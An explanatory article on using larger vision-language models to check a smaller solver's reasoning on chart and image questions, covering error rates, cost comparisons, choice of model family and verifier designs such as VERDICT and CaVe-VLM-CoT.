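# Larger vision-language models as verifiers of another model's reasoning

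## What a verifier model does

A verifier is a model that judges whether another model's work is correct. The other model, called the solver, takes a question, writes out its steps (the reasoning trace) and gives an answer. The verifier reads the question, trace and answer, and returns a verdict of accept or reject. Many verifiers also write feedback, which briefly explains what is wrong so that the solver can try again. In papers, the solver may also be called a generator, policy, actor or reasoner, and the verifier a critic or judge. When the question is about an image, both are usually vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. The verifier is often the larger model.

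### One question about a chart

Suppose a bar chart of a museum's yearly visitors, in thousands, shows 60 for 2019 and 40 for 2020. The question is how many times as many people came in 2019 as in 2020, and the right answer is 1.5. A small VLM writes that the 2019 bar is at 60, the 2020 bar is at 30, and 60 divided by 30 is 2.5, so it answers 2.5.

The trace contains a misread bar and a division error. A verifier could reject it for the division error alone, without opening the image. But if the feedback mentions only that error, the solver will correct the division and answer 2, which is still wrong, and the new trace will be internally consistent. The verifier can find the misread bar only by checking the chart again. Complete feedback would point out that the 2020 bar reaches 40, not 30, and that the last step should divide 60 by 40.

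Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, separate the same two sources of failure and note that one misreading can make a solution wrong even when its later steps are coherent. The corrected trace, with its answer of 2, is therefore harder to catch. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports this with an experiment on VLM judges. The judges readily distinguished a correct response from one with corrupted perception and reasoning, because they could reject the bad reasoning without referring to the image.

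Text-only work shows that wrong reasoning traces are often internally consistent. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) examined grade-school maths solutions by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, and found no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong ones. In one, the model multiplied the 16 eggs a farm produced by the 3 that its owner ate, then did every later calculation correctly. Hegde's detector, which checked each trace only against itself and the question, flagged 12% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly, but 18.3% of the correct traces.

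Strong solvers misread charts more often than they get the arithmetic wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted the incorrect steps in VisualProcessBench, a set of step-by-step solutions to image questions, and found that misreading the image was the most common cause. *DataVista* (2026), a test on charts in videos, includes a manual review of 120 wrong answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro, of which 47.5% were perceptual errors and 0.8% were pure arithmetic errors. Another 37.5% were failures to judge whether a fact supported a claim, often after the model had read the chart correctly. Bar charts are also easier to read than area and line charts, where the reader must infer values from a curve. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), the main failure across models was reading precise numbers, and it was worst on area and line charts.

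### Why people expect checking to be easier

Checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Solving x³ − 2x² − 5x + 6 = 0 takes some factoring or searching, but checking the proposed solution x = 3 takes one substitution: 27 − 18 − 15 + 6 = 0. The same is true of Sudoku and some searches for facts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer on a web-research benchmark and 18 to check one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave this asymmetry as a reason to train verifiers.

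There is some direct evidence, in text, that models are better at checking reasoning than at producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to frontier maths problems, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That is a low bar, though, because a verifier that accepted every step would be right about exactly the share that had been written correctly.

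The asymmetry also has limits in principle, which *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) sets out. If a question has a single right answer, checking is never harder than solving, because anyone who can solve the question can compare a proposed answer with their own. If it has many right answers, writing one may be easier than judging someone else's. The chart question has one right answer, so checking it is no harder than solving it. But that guarantee depends on solving the problem again, which saves no work and is only as reliable as the verifier's own solving.

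### Why an image may remove the advantage

To check that a bar in a chart reads 40, a verifier has to find the top of the bar and follow it across to the axis, as the solver had to, because there is no equation to substitute 40 into. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about medical images. It argues that a proposed answer gives the verifier a hypothesis, but not necessarily the visual evidence to test it. The verifier may then end up solving the problem again, having already seen a plausible answer.

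In one study, six open-weight VLMs answered five sets of medical image questions, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context without the answer key. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Hiding the first answer did not help much. When the models retried the questions they had got wrong without seeing their first answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

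These are small models checking themselves, and two other results in the study suggest that a separate verifier looking at a bar chart would do better. All six models accepted their own errors more readily than errors from the other five. Across five VLMs, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. Any verifier still faces the same underlying difficulty, because it has to find the detail that the solver missed.

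Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, compared images with text more directly. They took questions that a VLM could already answer, inserted one false statement about the image at the start of its thinking, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. On questions about natural scenes, the ten models averaged 50% with the image and 86% with a written description in its place. The gap was narrower for charts, at 69% with the image and 79% with the data table. Because the false statement was in the model's own thinking, these rates are a poor guide to how a verifier would do on another model's work, though the gap between image and text is more likely to carry over.

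A verifier can miss a false claim about an image even when it can read the image correctly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias* distinguishes judges that misread the image from judges that read it correctly when asked directly but still fail to penalize a response that contradicts the image. Using a larger model may fix the first problem but not the second.

Some evidence on images points the other way. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model, caption 500 photographs and then answer a yes-or-no question about each object it had wrongly mentioned. In one case the model described a clock on the wall, then correctly answered that there was none. Removing the objects that the model denied on questioning cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%. Captioning is open-ended and lets a model follow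 language habits, so a narrow question can correct more errors there than in a chart problem. Still, checking a chart solution can also involve a narrower question than the solver faced, such as whether the 2020 bar reaches the line at 40.

*When to Rethink* (2026) comes closest to testing a larger verifier. InternVL3 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters checked answers from Qwen2.5-VL solvers with 3 and 7 billion, and either accepted them or sent them back for another try. Checking improved final accuracy on image questions, and larger verifiers generally helped more. That could be because checking is easier than solving or because a larger model interprets images better, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

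### Checking with and without the answer key

Verification can be reference-based or reference-free. *AutoVerifier* (2026) defines reference-based verification as giving the verifier the question, the known correct answer and the candidate. If the key for the chart question is 1.5, the verifier only has to recognize that "3/2" and "one and a half times" match it and that "2" does not. It doesn't need to look at the chart. In reference-free verification there is no key, so the verifier must work from the image, the question and the trace. Hegde uses "reference-free" more strictly, to exclude any separately trained judge model as well, but the term usually excludes only the key.

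In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a program computes the answer key for questions such as how much higher one year's bar is than another's, using data parsed from the chart. A baseline method in the same paper instead prompts a model to look at the image and decide whether the proposed answer is correct.

Having the answer key makes a large difference to a verifier's reliability. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scored 104,160 responses to competition maths problems with and without the key. The chance that a random correct response outscored a random wrong one was 0.983 with the key and 0.871 without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Different models did the two kinds of scoring, so the key may not account for the whole gap, and the test covered only text. Even so, a verifier's accuracy with a key is a poor guide to its accuracy in deployment, where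 it has no key.

### Three uses of a verdict

The oldest use of a verifier is to choose among a solver's answers. The system keeps the answer the verifier scores highest, or draws new ones until the verifier accepts one. Cobbe and colleagues did this for maths word problems in 2021, with verifiers trained to rank sampled solutions.

A verdict can also prompt a revision, which written feedback can guide. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of text. They separated three tasks: deciding whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, and rewriting the answer to fix it. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the models' critiques. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024) introduced a 13-billion-parameter VLM that grades answers about images against written criteria, and *Critic-V* (2024) paired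 a solver with a critic that returns written feedback on its reasoning about an image.

The third use of a verifier is to provide a reward in training, which changes the solver's weights so that it produces more of what the verifier accepts. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) trains a visual reasoner this way without labelled answers, partly on a language model's verdicts about the reasoner's plans and code. A mistaken verdict in training can affect how the solver answers every later question, whereas in the other two uses it spoils only one answer.

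### Counting a verifier's errors

Suppose a solver answers 100 chart questions and gets 60 right. A verifier then judges all 100 without the key.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 12 of 40, or 0.30. The false rejection rate, g, is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 0.10. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 54 of 66, or about 82%. The solver alone is right 60% of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between these two percentages, here 22 percentage points, the verifier gain.

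The figures are invented and fairly favorable to the verifier. At the false acceptance rate Jin and colleagues measured, about 28 of the 40 wrong answers would pass instead of 12, and precision would fall to roughly 66%.

Papers name these errors in different ways. For Lu and colleagues, and for Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors in training, a "false negative" is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Other authors treat the verifier as an error detector, so finding an error is the positive result and a false negative is a missed error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) uses the term for invented figures that a detector misses, and a prompt in *DatBench* (2026) warns a VLM judge against false negatives, meaning bad test items that it keeps. The meaning of "recall" also depends on which result counts as positive. In *Evaluating LLMs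 at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), it is the share of errors found, which in the table is 28 of 40, or 70%. Counted over correct answers, it would be 54 of 60, or 90%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

The denominator of a reported error rate also needs checking. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of some 226,000 maths responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. That figure is a share of the rejections, and its equivalent in the table is 6 of 34, or 18%. The false rejection rate in the table is 10%, because it is a share of the correct responses.

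In work on reasoning, "false positive" can also mean a right answer that rests on wrong reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues use the term this way, and *ViFP* (2025) later does so for images. A solver that misread the museum's bars as 90 and 60 would still arrive at 1.5. Checking the answer against the key would not catch the error, but a verifier asked to judge the steps should reject the solution.

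## Choosing a verifier and deciding whether it should be larger

Anyone who can run a larger model as a verifier can also ask it the question directly, so using it to check the small model's answers makes sense only if that costs less or produces more correct answers than having it answer.

### The larger model's own answer as the baseline

Suppose that one attempt by the solver takes 1 unit of computation, a check by the larger model takes 6, and a direct answer from the larger model takes 10. The system resamples, drawing new answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one, so each round takes 7 units. In the earlier example of 100 chart questions, the verifier accepted 66% of the answers. At that rate, the system needs 1/0.66, or about 1.5, rounds per question, and the total is 7/0.66 = 10.6 units, which is more than a direct answer takes. If a check takes 3 units instead of 6,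 the total falls to 4/0.66 = 6.1 units.

Resampling costs less than a direct answer when (s + c)/a is less than d, where s is the cost of an attempt, c the cost of a check, a the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and d the cost of a direct answer. With these figures, a check has to cost less than 5.6 units. The formula underestimates the cost of resampling because acceptance rates differ between questions. If the verifier accepts 92% of attempts on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, the average is still 66%, but the harder half needs an average of 2.5 rounds per question, which raises the overall average cost from 10.6 units to 12.6.

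A check takes little compute mainly when the verifier writes little, but a short check can be a poor one. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) showed four VLMs pairs of simple frame sequences, some with an object hidden under shuffled cups. The two sequences in a pair started and ended alike but differed in between. For each sequence, the model chose between the same two written accounts, so guessing would get both sequences right 25% of the time. When the verdict was read directly from the probabilities of the two answer letters, every model got both right less than 10% of the time. When the models reasoned in writing first, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 100%, GLM-4.5V 90% and InternVL3.5-38B 70%, while Molmo2-8B reached only 25%, no better than guessing. For the three that beat guessing, most of the gain came after the first 64 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. On ordinary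 video, where a model first has to find the event in question, written reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy, so a longer check is not always worth the extra compute.

A verifier may also solve the whole problem again, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification* (2025) with text-only models. This takes about as much computation as answering the problem. If the larger model then accepts only answers that match its own, resampling ends with the larger model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The check can do better only if it is more reliable than solving, for instance because the verifier only has to answer a narrower question.

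Either using the larger model as a verifier or having it answer alone can therefore be more accurate. In the chart example, 82% of the accepted answers were correct. If the larger model answers 85% of the questions correctly on its own, the only reason to use it as a verifier is to save money. If it answers 75% correctly, verification is more accurate, provided that the solver's later attempts are as good as its first.

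### Size in text-only tests

The earliest evidence on size, now mostly of historical interest, comes from Cobbe and colleagues. In 2021, they used GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters as solvers and verifiers for grade-school maths, with the verifier choosing among 100 solutions to each problem. A large solver with a small verifier did significantly better than a small solver with a large verifier. They suggested that the verifier might be relying on fairly coarse cues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

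Those verifiers gave a score without writing out any reasoning, so the result may understate what a larger verifier can add today. As in that experiment, though, a verifier that only selects among answers can't supply a correct one that the solver never produced.

Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that verification helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, roughly the step from 6 to 175 billion parameters. That comparison doesn't count the computation needed to generate and check many solutions. If computation grows in proportion to parameters, generating 100 solutions and checking each one with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much computation as generating one answer with the 175-billion-parameter model.

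Lu and colleagues ran a much broader test, using 37 newer text-only models and nine benchmarks covering maths, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. To study the effect of size, they used the 21 models that had been post-trained, meaning trained further to follow instructions or to reason. These ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and each judged the others' solutions as well as its own.

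Larger verifiers were consistently more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers. False acceptance did not consistently fall with size, and it often rose. This matters because verifiers with the same accuracy can differ considerably in how useful they are. In the chart example, the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 30% of wrong ones. Cutting false rejection to zero would make 88 of its 100 verdicts right, and 83% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Halving false acceptance to 15% would also make 88 verdicts right, but 90% of the accepted answers would be correct.

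Fewer false rejections save money because the system discards fewer good attempts. But a larger verifier won't necessarily make more of the final answers correct.

### Choosing a different model family

Whether the verifier came from a different model family had a clearer effect on how much it helped than its size did. Lu and colleagues compared models checking themselves, others in the same family, and models from other families. For the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the verifier gain was largest across families, smaller within a family and minimal in self-verification.

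Similarity between the models' solutions seems to explain part of this. The researchers converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors and measured how close the vectors were for each pair of models. The closer a verifier's own solutions were to the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. Across families, the gain fell significantly as similarity rose.

In two generations of Qwen models, post-training for reasoning raised false acceptance and lowered the gain when a model checked itself, but improved its checking of models from other families. Lu and colleagues think that strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

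These results count against using the 32-billion-parameter model in a series to verify the 8-billion-parameter one. The two probably share much of their training data and may share mistakes. No comparably broad test exists for images, but the medical VLMs that Jin and colleagues studied also accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Choosing a verifier from a different family reduces the overlap in mistakes but doesn't remove it, because both VLMs could still misread the same blurred label.

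### Problem difficulty and the strength of the solver

A larger verifier helps more on some questions than on others. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on 12 text-only benchmarks. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the average share of correct answers defined the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models.

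On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, with success rates of 10 to 30%, extra ability helped little. Accuracy levelled off at around 65% in maths and stayed flat in the other subjects (guessing would score 50%). One reason is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and can make mistakes in doing so. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems.

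Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as a filter for maths answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest problems, where even the weaker Qwen2.5-7B recognized most correct answers, and on the hardest, where neither verifier helped much.

Stronger solvers' errors were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong solvers tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

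That pattern favors pairing a small solver with a large verifier. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points. Over the full sets of problems, filtering closed 30 to 50% of the gap for most pairs of weaker and stronger solvers. In one case, a weak solver with a strong verifier matched a strong solver while using fewer tokens. But a large verifier's tokens cost more than a small solver's, so the token count doesn't show which system was cheaper.

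Images may weaken this advantage. If a small VLM misreads a bar in a chart and then calculates correctly from that value, its text contains no contradiction, so the false acceptance rate could be closer to the rate Zhou and colleagues found for strong solvers.

### A direct comparison of verifiers on image questions

In *Guided Verifier*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several VLMs as verifiers for the same solver, Qwen3-VL-8B. The verifier read each reasoning step as the solver wrote it and returned guidance before the next one. Sun and colleagues also trained the solver by reinforcement learning with the verifier in the loop, rewarding correct answers and, to a smaller degree, steps the verifier did not object to.

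One verifier was a second copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, trained for the job on 2,792 dialogues in which a guide corrects a solver's mistakes. The table gives the system's accuracy with each verifier on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, and on MMMU, which covers university subjects.

| Verifier | MathVerse (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.55 | 65.00 |
| GPT-4o | 52.34 | 71.11 |
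| Qwen3-VL-8B, specially trained | 51.07 | 72.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.84 | 66.00 |
| QVQ-72B | 49.87 | 65.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no special training | 49.62 | 69.56 |

Comparing the two Qwen3-VL models without special training comes closest to isolating the effect of size. Moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the MathVerse score by 1.2 points and lowered the MMMU score by 3.6. QVQ-72B, the largest open model in the table, scored below the 32-billion-parameter model on both tests. Special training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 1.5 points on MathVerse and 2.6 on MMMU, putting it ahead of both larger open models.

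These differences are small, and the scores were published without margins of error, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. GPT-4o is 1.3 points ahead of the trained verifier in the MathVerse scores that Sun and colleagues cite, although they write that their verifier "outperforms" GPT-4o in this role. The trained verifier leads by one point on MMMU.

A strong average on MathVerse does not guarantee that a verifier is good at checking visual work. The benchmark presents each problem in several versions, from ones that state most of the information in text to one that puts everything in the image. On the version dominated by text, the system scored about the same with the trained verifier (61.68%) as with GPT-4o (61.55%). On the version with everything in the image, it scored 42.01% with the trained verifier, 48.60% with GPT-4o, and 43.91% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the overall leader.

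The solver learned with a verifier present, so the scores reflect both how well the verifier teaches and how well it checks. Sun and colleagues separated these effects by testing an untrained solver. Without a verifier, it scored 46.83% on MathVerse. An untrained verifier of the same size lowered that to 45.69%, and the specially trained one raised it to 47.23%. Most of the improvement in the main comparison therefore depended on training the solver as well.

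GPT-4o provides the clearest comparison between guiding a small solver and answering directly. On MathVerse, it scored 48.88% by itself, and the combined system scored 52.34%. On MMMU, the scores were 67.33% and 71.11%. The combined system did better only after the solver had been trained, and it called GPT-4o at every step.

A stronger model answering directly can outperform a model paired with a verifier. Gemini-2.5-Pro alone scored 78.78% on MMMU, well above every combination in the table, but its 50.76% on MathVerse was lower than four of them. Which approach is better depends on the task and on which large model is available.

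### Tests that change only the verifier's size

The InternVL3 experiment in *When to Rethink* kept the solver fixed and changed only the size of the verifier. Larger verifiers generally helped more, but a verifier did not have to be better than the solver at answering the questions itself. InternVL3-2B scored lower than the solver, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on all three benchmarks when each answered alone, yet adding it as a verifier improved the solver's results on all three.

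Part of that improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the verdict. After a rejection, the solver received a prompt saying that a verifier disagreed and that it should think again. The experiment also compared the system only with the small solvers answering unchecked, so it doesn't show whether InternVL3-38B would have done better answering the questions itself.

The largest reported effect of verifier size comes from *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026). The system uses retrieved documents to answer school science questions, about half of which include images. A VLM verifier checks the citations and image descriptions, and if it finds a serious failure, the system searches again, for up to three attempts. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter verifier with Qwen2.5-VL-32B raised the share of correct verdicts from 9.9% to 52.5%. Verification raised answer accuracy by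 4.3 points with the smaller verifier and 16.7 points with the larger one.

Random accept-or-reject verdicts would be right about half the time, so the smaller verifier's 9.9% suggests that it was failing systematically, and the larger verifier's 52.5% is hardly better than chance. The larger verifier may have helped partly by triggering more searches, whether or not its objections were sound. Some of the gain could also have come from better directions for the search, since its feedback met the researchers' standard in 27.4% of cases, compared with none for the smaller model.

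The 32-billion-parameter verifier might well have matched the full system by answering the questions directly. The system reached 87.1% on a sample from the ScienceQA benchmark. In *When to Rethink*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller relative of the verifier, correctly answered 84.6% of ScienceQA's image questions without help, though the two sets of questions differ.

Total size is also a poor guide to which part of a model has grown. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) tested verifiers that match camera images and instructions to robot actions. The versions with 250 and 500 million parameters had image encoders of the same size, and the larger version did better mainly because its text encoder was seven times as large. A larger VLM can likewise have a bigger language model but the same image encoder, so it may reason better about a chart without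 reading it more precisely.

Some useful behavior doesn't improve steadily with size. In a very small text-only test, *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (Yin, 2026) measured how often models kept asking for missing evidence instead of giving an unsupported answer. The 7-billion-parameter model kept asking in 11 of 15 cases, the 14-billion one in none and the 32-billion one in 5.

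### Testing candidates on the solver's own mistakes

Public rankings of judges can be a poor guide to choosing a verifier because they may test a different skill. Multimodal RewardBench 2, for example, tests whether models can predict which responses people prefer, not whether they can find a misread bar in a chart. *MJ1* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 scored 70 to 76% on this benchmark, and the best open models about 64%.

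Even a test of correctness can lead to the wrong choice of verifier if it contains the wrong kind of error. Weng and Huang showed this with 400 videos and two kinds of false statement. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. One false statement was that the phone never appears, and the other was that the jars are fully visible when it does. A verifier can reject the first just by finding the phone, but to reject the second it must check whether the jars are partly hidden.

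Solvers' mistakes are usually closer to wrong details than to denials. Weng and Huang chose one verifier for its accuracy on denials and another for its accuracy on wrong details, selecting each from four VLMs used with and without written reasoning. On new examples with wrong details, the first verifier was 8.9 points less accurate than the second. It also recovered only about half as much accuracy when ranking another model's answers.

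The same thing could happen with charts. A test set built by inserting references to bars that don't exist would favor verifiers that notice missing objects. A verifier could do very well on that test and still miss errors like the museum solver's, which was to read 30 where the bar reached 40.

### A rule for choosing

A team can compare verifiers using a few hundred of the solver's own answers to questions from the intended task, scored against an answer key. The larger model answers the same questions, and the team records its accuracy and cost. Each candidate verifier then judges the solver's answers without the key, and the team runs the complete system on a sample to measure its final accuracy and cost. If the larger model's direct answers are at least as accurate as the complete system's and cost no more, the team should use them without a verifier.

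Where verification is worthwhile, model family is the first thing to vary when choosing a verifier. The candidates should include at least one capable model from outside the solver's family, even if it is smaller than the largest model within the family. The evidence for this is mostly text-only, so the final choice should be based on the trial on the solver's own answers.

Among models of the same family, the larger verifier is worth paying for if it accepts fewer of the solver's wrong answers, particularly those based on misreading the image. If it only rejects fewer correct answers, it is worth paying for only when the savings from fewer attempts cover its higher price. The larger model is least likely to be worth the extra money when the questions are very easy or very hard, or when the solver is already strong.

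A specially trained small verifier is worth including in the trial when the task is narrow and there are examples of the solver's errors to train on. The *Guided Verifier* results suggest that it can compete with a model four times its size that lacks this training. The trained verifier fell furthest behind GPT-4o on questions whose information is all in the image, so it makes sense to score those questions separately.

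## Deciding what the verifier sees and what it returns

A verifier's accuracy depends partly on what it is given and what kind of reply it must return. It can't catch an error in something it isn't shown. In some of Weng and Huang's video tests, having the verifier write out its reasoning before its verdict made a large difference.

### What to show the verifier

The verifier needs the image to catch a misread bar in a chart, and it needs the question to check that the solver computed the right quantity. A trace that correctly divides 40 by 60 contains no false statement, but it is still wrong if the question calls for a different calculation.

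The image also has to be sharp enough to read, because even a larger verifier can't recover detail lost in resizing. Rao and colleagues' CaVe-VLM-CoT system, which answers school science questions, shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before any model reads it. In a chart 1,120 pixels high, axis labels 12 pixels tall would shrink to 2.4 pixels.

A verifier that sees only the answer, 2.5, has to read both bars and do the division itself. It can't be misled by the solver's argument, but it also can't identify where the solver went wrong, and it would accept a right answer that came from misread bars.

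The full trace gives the verifier specific claims to compare with the chart, but Zhou and colleagues showed in text-only tests that a coherent trace can also be persuasive. One compromise is to hide the proposed answer until the verifier has read the chart independently.

Some systems check each step as the solver writes it, so they must also decide how to present the earlier steps. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) labels them "assumed correct" in every prompt. This keeps the check focused on the new step, but it can leave an earlier mistake undetected. Once the reading of 30 has passed, the verifier has no reason to recheck that bar, and it will accept "60 divided by 30 is 2".

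Retrieved documents help when a claim depends on facts outside the image, but they can also distract. In CaVe-VLM-CoT, giving the solver retrieved passages without verification lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 70.4%. The verifier reads the same passages, and Rao and colleagues did not test it without them, so the passages' effect on its verdicts is unknown. The chart question needs no outside facts, so its verifier is better off without retrieved passages.

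### Whole answers, steps or claims

A single verdict on the whole answer is enough for choosing among several attempts. If the verifier judges each step, its verdicts also show where the solver should start again. But one step can contain both a true claim and a false one, such as "the 2019 bar is at 60 and the 2020 bar is at 30". Judging each claim separately splits that step into two narrow questions about the chart.

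More verdicts also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and the system rejects any answer with a flagged claim. If these mistakes are independent, the system will reject 14% of fully correct answers with three claims and 40% of those with ten. A claim-level check therefore needs rules about which flags justify rejecting an answer.

It also needs a final check of the answer as a whole. Every claim in a trace can be true even when the conclusion doesn't follow from them or the solver has answered only half of the question.

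### A claim-level check in practice

In CaVe-VLM-CoT, for example, the solver, an 11-billion-parameter VLM, cites a retrieved passage or the question's image for its claims. Another component then adds citations the solver left out, so the verifier may object to a citation the solver never wrote.

The verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the full trace, the passages and the images. For each cited claim, it checks whether the passage exists and supports the claim. It also checks whether any image description contradicts the image.

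The verifier replies in a fixed format. It first reports whether it found no, minor or major hallucinations. For each hallucination, it quotes the claim, names the problem (such as a fake citation or misrepresented evidence) and states what the evidence shows. It ends with a verdict, a confidence level of high, medium or low, and either the letter of the correct answer or "inconclusive".

A simple program can parse this reply and choose the next step. A major hallucination always triggers another search for evidence, while a minor one does so only if the verifier's confidence is medium or low. The feedback goes to the model that writes the search queries, and that model then searches for better evidence for the solver.

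To limit false alarms, Rao and colleagues instruct the verifier not to flag common-knowledge inferences, paraphrases of the question or claims that the evidence partly supports. The last rule needs to be stricter for chart questions, because a step that reads one bar correctly and the other wrongly is partly supported and would go unflagged.

Two failures in *VERDICT* show how overly strict judges can lead to wrong answers. In one, the solver working without judges correctly noticed a blind partly covering a window, but the system with judges concluded that no window had a blind. In the other, the question asked about a step stool that was not visible. Without judges, the solver assumed that a stool would stand on the floor, below a notebook at table height, and answered correctly. The judges penalized that inference, and the system answered incorrectly. An exemption for common knowledge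 might have prevented the second failure.

A numbering mismatch can also make valid citations look fabricated. The solver in CaVe-VLM-CoT receives a numbered list of up to ten passages, at most five from each search query. If the verifier's list leaves out passage 3, the solver's passage 4 becomes the verifier's passage 3, and every later number shifts. The verifier then checks claims against the wrong passages, reports correct citations as fabricated and triggers needless retries. Rao and colleagues avoid this by building both lists with the same filters and limits. Giving each passage a permanent label would be a simpler safeguard.

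Citations are less useful for images because they point to the whole image. If the solver cites the chart for its incorrect reading of 30, the citation is still valid. Rao and colleagues tried retrieving parts of images instead, but this worked worse than retrieving only text.

The system also shows why a verdict needs a precise definition. Rao and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched a label they had constructed, and 52.5% did. The label tells the verifier to accept a response only if the answer is right, its citations score at least 0.7 for support, and the passages support more than half of its factual sentences. Accepting a correct answer with weak citations therefore counts as an error. In the final system, the average response fell below both citation thresholds, so the 52.5% is a poor guide to how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. The smaller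 verifier's 9.9% may also partly reflect this strict label. Returning separate verdicts on the answer and its support would avoid the confusion.

The confidence level was not very informative either. It was appropriate in 49.4% of cases, even though the scoring always counted "medium" as appropriate. In the most common remaining failure, the verifier rejected the solver's correct answer but could not name a better one. Rao and colleagues suggest keeping the solver's answer when the verifier has no better one.

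### Three judges and a consensus score

In VERDICT, Sinha and colleagues have the verifiers return several scores instead of a written reply. The solver, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes three candidates for the next step. Three more copies of the same model score each candidate from 0 to 1. One judges whether the image supports the step, one whether it follows logically, and one whether it fits the context and helps answer the question. None of them has special training or sees the others' scores.

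A formula then moves each score toward the other two:

s = (m + λr) / (1 + λ)

Here r is the judge's original score, s is its adjusted score, and m is the average of the other two judges' adjusted scores. A larger weight λ keeps s closer to r. The weight is 1.5 for the image judge, 1.0 for the logic judge and 0.8 for the context judge. Each adjusted score depends on the others, so the system solves the three equations together, and they always have exactly one solution. The system calculates this "consensus" from one round of scores, without the judges conferring.

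Suppose the image, logic and context judges give a step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77, with an average of 0.71. Their average distance from that value, which Sinha and colleagues call the dispersion, is 0.11. The system accepts a step only if the average is above 0.6 and the dispersion is below 0.1, so it rejects this one. It would accept a step with three scores of 0.7, which have the same average before adjustment, because the judges agree.

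If several candidates pass, the system uses the one with the highest average. If none passes, which happened on about 15% of steps, it subtracts each candidate's dispersion from its average and uses the candidate with the highest result.

The weights make a low score from the image judge count more. If that judge gives 0.3 and the others give 0.9, the adjustment lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.66. The average rises slightly if the logic judge gives the low score instead. The paper's main text states that the adjustment leaves the average unchanged, but the derivation in its supplement shows that this is exactly true only if the weights are equal.

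Across six image benchmarks, VERDICT raised average accuracy from 66.31% to 70.15%, with gains ranging from 1.62 points on science diagrams to 5.95 on questions about depth and distance. Choosing a candidate at random gave 66.87%. Choosing the one with the highest plain average of the judges' scores gave 68.70%, so the consensus method accounts for about 1.5 of the 3.8 points gained. The full system took 3.8 times as long as the solver alone, mostly because it wrote three candidates for each step.

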